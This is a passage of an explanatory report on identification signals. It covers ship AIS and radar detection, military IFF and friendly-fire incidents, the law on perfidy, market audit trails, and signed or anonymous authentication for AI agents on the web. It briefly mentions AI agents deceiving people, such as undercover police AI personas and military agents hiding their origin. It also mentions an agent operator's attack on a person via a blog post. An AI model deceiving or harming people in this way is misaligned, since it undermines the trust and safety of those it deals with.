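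Radar images are especially useful because they can be taken at night and through clouds. The system built by Paolo and colleagues detected more than 70% of vessels 25 meters long and more than 90% of those over 50 meters. It can find nearly every large tanker in an image but misses many fishing boats. Seguin and Mouillot note that it can't detect vessels shorter than 15 meters.

Radar can also help on the open ocean. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, were not broadcasting. These silent vessels accounted for about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Analysts could not have learned this from AIS alone, because a vessel that never broadcasts leaves no gap in the data.

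The two radar satellites that Paolo and colleagues used passed over most coastal waters only about once every six days, so a ship could switch off AIS, meet another vessel and resume broadcasting between two images. Coverage has since improved in some respects. Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026) describes photographing coastal waters around the world every one to three weeks with a different set of satellites, which can detect smaller boats. These ordinary photographs nearly tripled the number of vessels the organisation could detect, according to its *Message from the CEO*, but they need daylight and reasonably clear skies.

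Identity is harder to check than position. If a tanker uses the name of a demolished ship of similar length but broadcasts its true position, the radar image will match the broadcast. Global Fishing Watch is training models to recognise individual ships from their appearance, and hopes to identify tankers that evade ordinary tracking. If this works, switching off AIS will be a less effective way to keep a ship anonymous. That would help to enforce sanctions, but a military could use similar methods to find a tanker like the *Kiku*.

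### Equipment that is harder to tamper with

The IMO has responded to forgery by making AIS equipment harder to alter. From 2029, new installations should detect attempts to disable them and block unauthorised changes to the data. Only an authorised agent of the manufacturer should be able to change the IMO number. The equipment should also broadcast a unique number, which the manufacturer must mark on the device. The IMO resolution that set these standards refers to the "shadow fleet", the tankers and other ships that evade sanctions and safety rules.

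These measures should stop a crew from typing a demolished ship's IMO number into a new device. An inspector could also compare the number on the device with the one in the ship's past broadcasts. But most ships can keep their old equipment, and the standard does not require a digital signature. A forger with a different transmitter could copy another ship's identity and equipment number, and the message alone would not reveal the forgery. The *Khat Shekan* probably never existed, so whoever invented it did not need to tamper with any ship's AIS.

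## Armed forces: encrypted recognition signals and the ban on false identity

An AIS broadcast reaches friends and enemies alike, so a warship that turns it off to hide from enemies also hides from its allies. To recognise each other in combat, armed forces use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange that only allies can complete. An aircraft can therefore identify itself to its own side without answering an enemy. The law of war permits this silence and many kinds of lies, but it forbids some, such as posing as an ambulance in order to kill.

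### Challenge and reply

Radar can show that an aircraft is approaching but not whose it is. An IFF interrogator therefore sends a radio challenge in the same direction as the radar beam, and the aircraft's transponder answers. Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report to Congress, describes the encrypted version then in use, called Mode 4:

1. The interrogator sends a challenge with up to 32 pulses of encrypted data.
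2. The transponder uses a secret key to check that the challenge came from an ally. If not, it stays silent, so an enemy cannot make the aircraft reveal itself.
3. If the challenge is valid, the transponder sends three pulses after one of 16 possible delays.
4. The interrogator has the same key, so it knows which delay is correct and accepts only that one.

An enemy who guesses the delay will be right once in 16 tries. A single correct reply therefore proves little, but four in a row would happen by chance only once in 65,536 attempts.

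Both sides of the exchange hold the same key, unlike the key pairs used for digital signatures. Anyone who steals it can pose as a friend and trick real friends into answering. An enemy could even record a valid challenge and send it again later. Armed forces therefore change the keys often and have to deliver each new one secretly to every aircraft, ship and missile battery. Some US air defense units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so much trouble that they couldn't train properly with IFF.

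Changing the keys also prevents a former ally with an old key from passing as a friend, even though it keeps any equipment it received. Syria fought on the American side in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that such an ally might later be an enemy. Withholding new keys can also force users to replace outdated equipment. According to RTX, which sells IFF systems, the US stopped producing Mode 4 keys in June 2020 to make everyone move to the newer Mode 5.

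### What no reply means

A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence of an enemy because the aircraft may be a neutral airliner, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder or an outdated key. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off to stay hidden, as Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) explains. Fighter pilots are therefore supposed to have positive evidence that a target is hostile, in addition to the lack of a friendly reply, before they fire.

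How much evidence a crew should want depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, H the harm if a hostile aircraft gets through, and F the harm of shooting down a friend. Firing does less expected harm than waiting if pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + H)

If shooting a friend and letting an enemy through are equally bad, the crew should fire only when an enemy is more likely than not. If letting an enemy through is nine times worse, a 10% chance is enough. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until it proves otherwise, because a single attacker can cripple the carrier. Fighter pilots defending a wide area, with more defenses behind them, assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly.

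Mode 5 includes a last safeguard for friendly forces that are silent on purpose. Just before firing, a weapon system can send a "lethal interrogation", which a transponder answers even if its crew has put it on standby. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), found after a 2013 exercise that the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships, both of which have shot down friendly jets, could not yet make full use of this safeguard.

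### The Tornado shot down in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew challenged the jet by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

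The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports no firm evidence that the jet answered any challenge during its mission. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting.

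Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left Mode 1 working.

The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot. The Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched it.

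The number of friendly aircraft supports the British view. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If one flight in a thousand had a dead transponder, there would have been 41 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so without other evidence a silent object would be friendly about four times out of five. The Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software.

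Eleven days after the Tornado incident, two Patriot batteries both mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile. The matching errors made the operators more confident, and they shot the jet down, killing the pilot (Newdick, 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*).

The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange a real challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off.

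### The jet shot down by USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two Navy Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more missiles.

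The known IFF faults were on the ship. The cruiser's equipment sometimes failed to display Mode 5 replies or displayed old information, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The operators on duty did not know this. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just taken over from another shift and saw the jets as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, were working.

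Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three similar cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its findings. He writes that the ship's missile system won't fire at a target that has given a valid Mode 5 reply, but that some replies were getting stuck in the ship's software. By his account, at least one operator did receive a valid reply from the jet before the ship shut down part of its radar coverage to land a helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, the crew labeled it a missile. If Eyer is right, the safeguard failed because valid replies didn't reach the missile system.

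The investigators concluded that, despite the equipment problems, the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and did not mention IFF. But officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

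Apparent friendly fire brought down three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, and on 4 December a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It is too early to say whether IFF played a part.

### Lawful ruses and perfidy

Encryption, rather than law, stops an enemy from faking a friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Military manuals have long listed the use of enemy passwords and radio codes among lawful tricks. The main treaty rules on deception are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified it, but lawyers generally regard its definition of perfidy as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty.

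Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A fighter commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the law requires one of them to protect the other, while intending to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The same article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which mislead the enemy but not about whether anyone is entitled to legal protection.

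Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross and similar signs, even if nobody is hurt. Under Article 39, armed forces may never use a neutral country's flags or uniforms, and may not use the enemy's while attacking or to assist military operations. Price (2020) explains that the ban on perfidy covers deception that falls between the misuse of recognised signs and ordinary ruses. Civilians wear no special sign, so a rule about signs alone would not stop soldiers from posing as civilians.

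These rules do not require forces to announce themselves to the enemy, though soldiers must generally distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack. The law is strict about claims of protection because everyone must be able to rely on them, including enemy gunners with whom a medic cannot share a secret key in advance. If fighters often misused the red cross, gunners would start to ignore it and real ambulances would be attacked.

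Protective signals can also be electronic. An annex to the Protocol lets medical aircraft identify themselves by transponder, so sending a medical code from a combat aircraft would be a false claim of protection. Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello* quotes the legal scholar Nils Melzer on an army's similar use of protective signals to disguise combat vehicles as medical transports.

Warships have more freedom to use false identities because Article 39 leaves the older rules on flags at sea in place. Those rules let a warship approach under a false flag, but it must show its own before it attacks. In November 1941, the German raider *Kormoran* posed as a Dutch merchant ship until the Australian cruiser *Sydney* came close. German survivors said they raised their own flag before firing. The *Sydney* sank, and all 645 people on board died. A warship may not pose as a hospital ship or a passenger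 ship carrying civilians. A false merchant identity on AIS looks like a modern false flag, and the same limits should arguably apply.

### False identity in cyber operations

The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding work written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, applies these rules to cyber operations. The experts agreed that armed forces may not misuse protective signs online, but disagreed about what counts as a protective sign. Suppose an army sends an email from the domain name of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Some experts thought this lawful under Article 38 if the email didn't display the emblem. Others thought it unlawful because readers would reasonably rely on the address. The second view seems better suited to software, which usually checks names and keys rather than images of the emblem.

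The ban on perfidy doesn't cover cyber operations that affect only data or property, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*. An agent that posed as a hospital's software to erase an army's files would not commit perfidy, though it might break other rules. The International Criminal Court's crime of perfidy is narrower than the ban in Article 37 because it covers killing and wounding but not capture, as the Case Matrix Network notes.

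The experts also disagreed about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Their example was malware that poses as a message from a doctor's system and stops an enemy commander's pacemaker. Most considered this perfidy, because the attacker had betrayed the device's trust. The minority thought that the law protects only human trust, which is also Price's position. The text refers to an adversary's "confidence", a word that fits a person better than a device. But if false medical signals repeatedly fooled an automated air defense system, its owners would probably program it to ignore such signals, including those from real medical aircraft.

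### Military agents, security scanners and undercover work

These rules predate today's AI agents, so we can only infer how they apply to them. A military agent on an enemy network would probably not have to disclose that it is an AI or say whom it works for. It could hide its origin or use a stolen password, much as a soldier may use an enemy's password, but it could not lawfully pose as a Red Cross delegate to lure someone into an ambush.

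The law of war does not govern ordinary security work, but some security scanners identify themselves voluntarily. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre searches the country's internet-connected systems for known weaknesses. It publishes the addresses it scans from, labels its web requests and lets owners opt out. Owners can then tell its scans from attacks. An impostor could copy the label but would have trouble receiving replies sent to the Centre's addresses. However, a malicious site can also recognize the scanner and show it a harmless page, the trick Zychlinski described.

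Unlike soldiers, undercover investigators have to use false identities. In 2025, 404 Media reported that police in Arizona had paid for AI personas that posed as people online to draw out suspects. A persona that identified itself as a police AI would be useless, and AI disclosure laws often make exceptions for undercover work.

Some false identities harm people outside the investigation. In 2007, an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press editor to send tracking software to a teenager suspected of bomb threats. When the news agency found out in 2014, it objected that such tricks make people less willing to trust real reporters. The FBI later required senior approval for impersonating journalists. Police could require similar approval for AI agents to pose as reporters, doctors or lawyers, while letting them pose as ordinary customers without it.

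Undercover officers also need to recognise one another. US police enter planned operations into restricted databases such as RISSafe, which warn them if another agency will be working nearby. Two allied AI agents defending a network might similarly treat each other as intruders. An IFF-style exchange using a shared key could let them recognise each other without revealing themselves to an attacker.

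The friendly-fire cases suggest some precautions for such a system. Each agent should exchange real signals with an ally after it starts running, because a test beforehand could miss a later fault, as it did on the Tornado. The software that checks replies should raise an alarm when it stops working, or its users may wrongly conclude that another agent has not replied. An agent that gets no reply could also block the unidentified agent's access while a person investigates, an option that the *Gettysburg*'s crew did not have against what they took for an approaching missile.

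## Financial markets: trading algorithms known to the regulator and anonymous to rivals

On most stock exchanges, an algorithm can buy shares without other traders learning whose it is. The exchange records which client and algorithm were responsible for the order, and regulators can obtain that record. This is the clearest established example of an identification signal that gives one reader a lot of information and another almost none. The system depends on licensed exchanges and brokers, which AI agents on the open internet can mostly avoid.

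### Why a large investor hides its orders

Large orders move prices. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares that currently cost $50, and every 10,000 shares that anyone buys push the price up by 5 cents. If the fund buys in ten equal blocks, it pays $50.00 a share for the first block, $50.05 for the second and $50.45 for the last. Altogether it pays $22,500 more than if the price had stayed at $50.

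Suppose a rival learns of the plan and buys 50,000 shares first. This raises the price to $50.25 before the fund starts, so the fund pays 25 cents more per share, or $25,000 in total. The rival paid $50.10 on average and can sell at a profit once the fund's purchases push the price higher. Traders call this front-running. Real prices move less regularly than in this example, but a fund whose plan leaks can expect to pay more.

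Funds usually split a large order into small pieces, which an algorithm sends out over hours or days. This works only if rivals can't tell that the pieces belong together. If each piece carried the fund's name, traders who knew how much the fund usually buys could guess after the first few that many more were coming. A permanent pseudonym would help little, because rivals could add up the orders under it. On exchanges that publish only an order's price and quantity, other traders can't link the pieces.

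The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described a case of front-running in its *Complaint* (2022) against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, and Alan Williams, who had retired from the industry. On the morning of 8 July 2022, the two exchanged texts, and Williams bought 69,000 shares in a Californian drinks company. A few minutes later, the funds that Billimek traded for bought at least 64,343 of the same shares. Williams sold all of his at 10:43, just as the funds finished buying. The pair repeated this twice that day, and Williams made about $169,900, or roughly a dollar a share.

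Anonymity on the exchange could not protect the funds, because Billimek knew about their orders before they reached the exchange. A company that runs AI agents for its users would also know their plans in advance, and its employees could leak them in the same way.

### What an order carries in the European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, came with detailed rules on record-keeping. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), exchanges and similar trading venues must record who was involved in each order:

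| Field | What the venue records |
|---|---|
| Submitting firm | The member of the venue that sent the order |
| Direct access | Whether a client sent the order itself through the member's connection |
| Client | The client for whom the member sent the order |
| Investment decision | The person or algorithm inside the member firm that decided to trade |
| Execution | The person or algorithm inside the firm that was responsible for carrying out the order |
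| Intermediary | Any member that passed the order on in another member's name |

The venue's records identify companies by a standard 20-character code, people by a national identifier, and algorithms by a code of up to 50 letters and digits. The venue also records the time of every change or cancellation, and whether the order was part of a market-making strategy, in which a firm regularly offers both to buy and to sell.

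Trade reports have separate fields for the decision and the execution because either can be abusive. A portfolio manager may have a legitimate reason to buy a share, while the algorithm that places the orders manipulates the share's price. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which covers reports of completed trades, gives this risk as the reason for identifying whoever chooses where and how to execute an order. If several people or algorithms were involved in the execution, the firm names the one primarily responsible.

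An algorithm's identification code doesn't reveal what the algorithm does, so investigators have to ask the firm. All running copies of the algorithm share the same code, whereas the agent IDs proposed by Chan and colleagues would tell them apart. But each order has its own number and timestamp, so a firm with good logs should be able to work out which copy sent it.

Other traders normally see none of the fields in the table. The venue holds them, and regulators can request them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) requires venues and investment firms to keep order records for five years. Firms must also report completed trades to the regulator by the end of the next working day. According to the text of the rules on Lexaris, a legal database, those reports include the full name and date of birth of any client who is a private individual.

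The order records have some gaps. If a firm combines several clients' orders, the client field shows only that the order is combined. The venue also records only the submitting firm's direct client, so if that client is acting for someone else, investigators have to trace the order from one company to the next.

EU regulators seem to find the algorithm codes useful. In July 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed ways to make reporting cheaper in its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence*, including a list of fields that regulators should stop prioritising. The algorithm codes are not on the list, and the five-year retention period stays. ESMA also wants firms to report each trade only once, through a single system that could start no earlier than late 2031. Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* explains that some versions of this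 system would store the whole EU's data centrally.

### Operator codes and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Orders on US futures exchanges carry a similar code. CME Group, the largest operator of these exchanges, requires an operator ID, known as Tag 50 after its number in the message format. It identifies the person who entered the order or, for an automated order, the person or team in charge of the system. Another field shows whether the order was manual or automated.

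Brokers and exchanges report every order for shares and options to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Regulators previously had to combine data from several incomplete systems. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) says this made it impractical to follow an order as brokers split it up and sent the parts to different markets. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the audit trail in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016.

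The audit trail identifies customers by pseudonyms. The broker's software converts a customer's Social Security number into another value and sends only that value to a separate part of the system. That part converts the value again into a permanent identifier, which the system attaches to the customer's orders but never discloses to the broker. Because the same person gets the same identifier at every broker, a regulator can follow one customer's trading across the whole market without knowing the customer's name.

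A regulator who needs the name can look up which brokers reported accounts under that identifier and ask one of them. The brokers therefore hold the names in escrow, although a regulator needs only to request a name, not obtain a court order.

### The case against Billimek and Williams

SEC staff used the audit trail to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he profited from it, according to the SEC (2022). His purchases would have looked like anyone else's to other traders, but a regulator could see that the same customer kept buying shortly before the same group of funds and selling shortly afterwards.

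His results were also suspiciously good. Before the scheme began in September 2016, the share of his invested money that went into profitable trades ranged from under 20% to over 70% from month to month. Afterwards it was mostly above 90%. But Chief Investment Officer's *Former TIAA Trader Sentenced to Nearly 6 Years* reports that he lost money overall on trades he held for longer than a day.

The audit trail could show that Williams was trading ahead of the funds, but not who was tipping him off. Billimek had used prepaid phones to hide his part in the scheme. Investigators linked him to the phones through evidence such as internet searches for the phone company and the fact that one of the prepaid phones was regularly near his own phone.

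Both men pleaded guilty in 2023. Billimek received a sentence of nearly six years, and in April 2025 a judge sent Williams to prison for a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insider Trader Gets Jail as SEC Reviews Tool That Caught Him* (2025). Theirs was one of the first criminal cases to draw on the audit trail, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Retiree Gets Jail for $47M Insider Trading Scheme* (2025).

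The case is good evidence that such records help investigators identify who made a trade, but weaker evidence that they deter fraud. The scheme lasted about six years and brought in more than $47 million, though the SEC was still building the audit trail for part of that time. Investigators might have found the pattern with the older systems, but they would first have had to know which brokers to ask.

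### The fight over one database

Critics of the audit trail worry about what hackers or the government could do with its data. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, an analysis by the law firm Katten, calls the trail one of the world's largest concentrations of sensitive financial data. The American Securities Association, a trade group, has called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of foreign hackers and warrantless government surveillance.

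The SEC has gradually removed the personal details. In 2020, it let brokers stop reporting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it exempted them from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of people with a Social Security or taxpayer number. The SEC reasoned that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get these details from brokers fairly efficiently. In January 2026, it extended the exemption to all customers, including companies and foreigners, and approved deleting the details already in the database.

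This looks like a good tradeoff, because a hacker who copies the database no longer gets a list of names, and an investigator needs only one more step to identify a suspect. However, the customer identifiers are permanent, so a few trades that an investor had disclosed publicly could expose the rest of their trading history. A private jet's long-lived pseudonym carries the same risk.

Removing the pseudonymous identifiers from the audit trail as well could make privacy worse, because regulators could end up handling more real identities. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, told the SEC that brokers would then have to answer more requests through "blue sheets," an older system regulators use to ask for trading records. Katten notes that this system has been criticized for sending Social Security numbers unencrypted.

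In April, the SEC (2026) asked the public how to change its audit trails in view of privacy, civil liberties, security and cost. On 20 November, it proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it. Congress would fund the trail, and the SEC hopes to save more than $100 million a year (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

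The proposal addresses cost and control more than privacy. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data as they do now, but directly to the government or a body it chooses. The American Securities Association welcomed the plan, even though it would give the government more direct control of records the group considers a surveillance risk. The SEC has also had a lapse with sensitive data, which Randall says strengthened calls to remove small investors' identifiers.

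### The gateway that AI agents lack

Market regulators can enforce these rules because investors have to go through licensed firms to reach an exchange. Brokers check who their customers are before opening an account, so an investor who refuses to identify themselves can't buy shares on an exchange, whereas a tanker can still sail with its AIS switched off. An exchange can reject an order with a missing code and fine or expel a member that sends false ones. Some shares change hands outside exchanges, but brokers handle those trades too and have to report them.

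The gateway also lets an exchange give different readers different information, because the exchange receives the whole order first and then publishes only part of it. Nobody can edit an ADS-B broadcast this way before strangers receive it.

AI agents on the open internet have no such gateway. An agent can contact almost any website from almost any computer, and internet providers see mostly encrypted traffic. Companies that host AI models can see what their users' agents are doing, but people can run a model on their own hardware or, like MJ Rathbun's operator, divide the work among several companies. A website can set rules for its visitors, but it may have trouble recognising agents, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over a shopping agent that did not identify itself.

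A government could try to create a gateway by requiring all agent traffic to go through licensed companies. As with compulsory IDs, it would have to distinguish agents from people or include people's traffic too. These companies would learn far more than a stockbroker does, including users' medical questions and job searches. Splitting up the information that links an agent to its principal, as China does between two agencies, would protect the principal's name but not necessarily the content of the traffic.

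The market model suits actions that already go through a licensed firm, such as bank transfers. A bank could record which agent ordered a payment and tell the seller only that the payment is valid. That record could help investigators trace fraud, but it would not have identified the operator behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, because the attack was a blog post, which can be published without a bank.

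AI agents that trade shares have to use the gateway, but the records may not reveal them. The EU's field for the investment decision covers only people and algorithms inside the firm that submits the order, and the firm leaves it blank if the decision came from elsewhere. If a customer's own AI agent picks the shares and sends the order through a broker, the record identifies the customer but need not show that an AI made the choice. If thousands of customers used agents built on the same model, and all the agents sold the same share at once, regulators could identify every customer without seeing that the agents shared a model. They would need another field for the agent or model that each customer used.

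## Signed web requests: how an agent proves who runs it, or only that it is trusted

A stock exchange can find out who sent an order, but a website can often identify a visiting agent only by the name in its User-Agent string, which anyone can copy. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet's main standards body, are working on a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which operators sign their agents' requests. Some of these engineers would prefer an agent to prove only that someone has vouched for it. A website could then limit an agent's visits without identifying its operator.

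### Names, addresses and passwords

Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of Web Bot Auth, that an agent may have to send an ordinary browser's name in its User-Agent string so that pages display properly, even if its operator would like to identify the agent.

Websites can also compare a visitor's network address with a list that the operator has published. But many operators rent their servers, so the addresses belong to a cloud company and are only loosely tied to the operator. Addresses are expensive to buy and may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. An operator could agree on a password with individual sites, but not with every site on the web.

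### Web Bot Auth step by step

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file on its website. The operator's identity is the address of this file, so it can replace a key and remain recognisable. Under DRIP, by contrast, a new key gives a drone a new identifier.
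2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address that leads to the key file. It also signs the time and an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The site downloads the key file, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site decides whether to serve the page, slow the agent down or refuse it.

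A simplified request might look like this:

```
GET /folding-bikes
Host: bikeshop.example
Signature-Agent: agents.example
Signature-Input: covers Host and Signature-Agent;
                 created 10:00; expires 10:05; key K7
Signature: 8c1f...e2
```

The first two lines are a request for a page from a bicycle shop. The Signature-Agent line shows where to find the public key, and the Signature-Input line lists what the agent's software signed and identifies the key it used.

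The shop may find the signature valid, find it invalid, or be unable to tell, perhaps because agents.example is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverifiable signature as one clue among others. They also forbid sites from discarding a stored key just because a download failed, since one outage could then invalidate an operator's keys everywhere.

The signature above covers the shop's name but not the page. Until 10:05, anyone who obtained a copy of the request, for instance from a leaked server log, could attach its signature to a request for any other page in the shop, or even to an order. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page's address, the type of request and a code calculated from any data it sends, but Web Bot Auth doesn't require it to.

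### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature ties the request to a key published at agents.example, but it doesn't show who runs that address or whether they are honest. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again under another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) similarly argues that knowing who sent a request does not tell a site whether to accept it.

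The signature doesn't identify the user either. The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed would distinguish one user's agent from another's, but under Web Bot Auth thousands of people using the same shopping agent may look like one visitor. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, warns in *Anonymous credentials* (2025) that if one of those users attacks a site, the site may block them all.

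Operators could add each user's identity to the signature, but Cloudflare considered the privacy risk unacceptable. By November 2026, sites could nevertheless use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. How any such ID affects privacy depends on whether it changes from site to site.

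A signature also does not show what the user has allowed. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a browser that runs on another company's computers. The agent and the browser can both sign the request. The site can then verify that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

An operator can also sign a statement of what the agent intends to do. But IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the charter of the group developing Web Bot Auth, rules out work on a standard vocabulary for intentions.

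A site learns almost nothing from an unsigned request, which could come from a person or an agent. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside the user's own browser and may be indistinguishable from the user. Loosemore advises businesses and public services to check an agent's signature and its user's permission, but also to limit risky actions, for example with spending caps. Those limits still work when a site mistakes an agent for a person.

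### Tokens that don't identify the sender

If a website's only concern is too many requests, it doesn't need to know who sends them. Under Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, an issuer gives each user a limited number of tokens, such as 100 an hour, and each request uses up one token. The company that runs an agent could check who is entitled to tokens. Apple already uses Privacy Pass to give people access to some of its services without linking their activity to their identity, according to Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox.

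The issuer has to sign each token so that nobody can forge one, but if it saw the token, it could recognise that token later. A blind signature lets the issuer sign a disguised version instead. In an example with small numbers, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer has published 3 and keeps 7 secret.

1. The agent chooses a random token, 17, and a secret disguise, 2. It sends the issuer 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves a remainder of 4.
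2. The issuer signs by calculating 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.
3. The agent divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets the signature, 8.
4. Later, the agent shows a website the token 17 and the signature 8. The site calculates 8³ = 512, which leaves 17, so the signature is valid. It also checks that nobody has used token 17 before.

The issuer saw 4 and 16, while the site saw 17 and 8. Almost any other token could have produced the same 4 with a different disguise, so the issuer and the site can't match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the issuer's secret.

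The agent needs a separate token for every request, and can't safely use one token at two sites because the sites could link the visits. It can use a newer kind of anonymous credential many times without making its visits linkable. In Cloudflare's tests, issuing a credential for 1,000 requests took a server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single tokens of one common type. Checking the credential took longer than checking a token, about 0.74 milliseconds per request instead of 0.06.

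These credentials rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. They also help with selective disclosure, in which an agent reveals only part of a credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes credentials made up of separate claims that the holder can present when asked. For example, a bank could certify that an agent acts for Alice and may spend $100. The agent could then show a bicycle seller the spending limit without revealing Alice's name. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could show that it can afford a $65 bicycle without revealing the $100 limit.

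### A site that allows each agent 100 requests a day

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes how a website could limit each agent's requests without learning which agent is which. For example, a bicycle marketplace could allow each agent 100 requests a day.

1. The agent registers with an anchor, an organisation that checks agents against a published policy. The anchor might require the operator to be a registered company. If the agent qualifies, the anchor gives it a signed endorsement.
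2. On its first visit of the day, the agent gives the marketplace a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid endorsement. It also sends a number calculated from the endorsement, the marketplace's name and the date. If the agent asks for a second allowance that day, the number will be the same and the marketplace can refuse. At another site the number would be different, so the two sites can't use it to recognise the agent.
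3. The marketplace issues a credential with 100 credits and a serial number that only the agent can see.
4. With its next request, the agent reveals the serial number and proves that it has at least one credit left. The marketplace checks that the serial number is new to it. It then issues a replacement credential with one credit fewer and another hidden serial number.
5. After 100 requests, the agent can no longer prove that it has a credit left.

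The marketplace never sees how many credits an agent has left. If it did, it could guess that an agent with 63 credits was the one that had 64 a minute earlier. If 500 endorsed agents visit in a day, the marketplace can be sure they make at most 50,000 requests in total, but the credentials don't show which agent made any given request.

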